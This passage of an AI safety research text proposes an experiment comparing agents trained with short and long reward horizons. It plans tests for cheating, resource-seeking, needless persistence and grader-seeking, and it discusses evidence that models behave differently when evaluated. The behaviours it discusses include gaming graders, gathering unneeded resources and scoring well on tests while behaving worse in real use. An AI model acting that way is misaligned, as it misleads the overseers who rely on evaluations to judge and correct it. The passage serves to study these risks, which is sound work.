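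Such an experiment would need to separate how long the agent has been working from how far ahead its reward extends. Suppose a three-hour programming job has six half-hour stages, each with its own score, r₁ to r₆. Three copies of one model could each train on it in a different way.

| Group | What the agent has at the start of stage k | Scores that count for an action in stage k |
|---|---|---|
| A: short work | Files from the earlier stages, empty history | rₖ |
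| B: long work, short reward | Files and full history | rₖ |
| C: long work, long reward | Files and full history | rₖ + … + r₆ |

Groups B and C would do the same work, receive the same kinds of scores and use almost the same compute. They would differ only in how distant the consequences counted in their reward were. If C later cheated or gathered resources more than B, that would be direct evidence that rewarding distant consequences encourages that behavior. If B and C behaved alike but differed from A, the difference would more likely come from experience of long sessions.

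The comparison with group A would be harder to interpret because rereading a long history takes compute. With equal compute, group A would complete more stages and receive more grades, so the researchers would need to report results both at equal compute and at equal numbers of grades. All three groups should also use the same harness. Moonshot, which trained Kimi K3 with its earlier thinking kept in context, warns that the model can become highly unstable if a harness does not pass that thinking back.

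Group C would probably learn more slowly than B, since later scores add noise. Comparing checkpoints with similar success rates would help keep differences in ability from being mistaken for differences in motive. Each group would also need several training runs, because Krueger and colleagues found that the same algorithm can learn different behaviour in different runs.

Researchers would then test the trained models on tasks unlike those in training. To test for resource-seeking, they could offer extra machines, money or access that the task doesn't need, and see whether long-reward training had produced the instrumental subgoals that theorists predict. To test for persistence, they could assign some tasks that are already finished, some that are impossible, and some that are blocked until the user gives permission, then count the unnecessary steps and how often the model stopped to ask.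 To test for grader-seeking, they could use the invented documents from Højmark and colleagues.

These rates should be measured per opportunity, since a model has more chances to misbehave in a longer run. Distinguishing a 5 per cent rate from an 8 per cent rate with reasonable reliability would take about 1,000 independent opportunities in each group, before allowing for variation between training runs.

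The tests would also need to resemble real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the safety decisions of six models studied by OpenAI in evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. If training on longer episodes made a model better at guessing a test's purpose, the model could score better on the test without behaving any better in real use.
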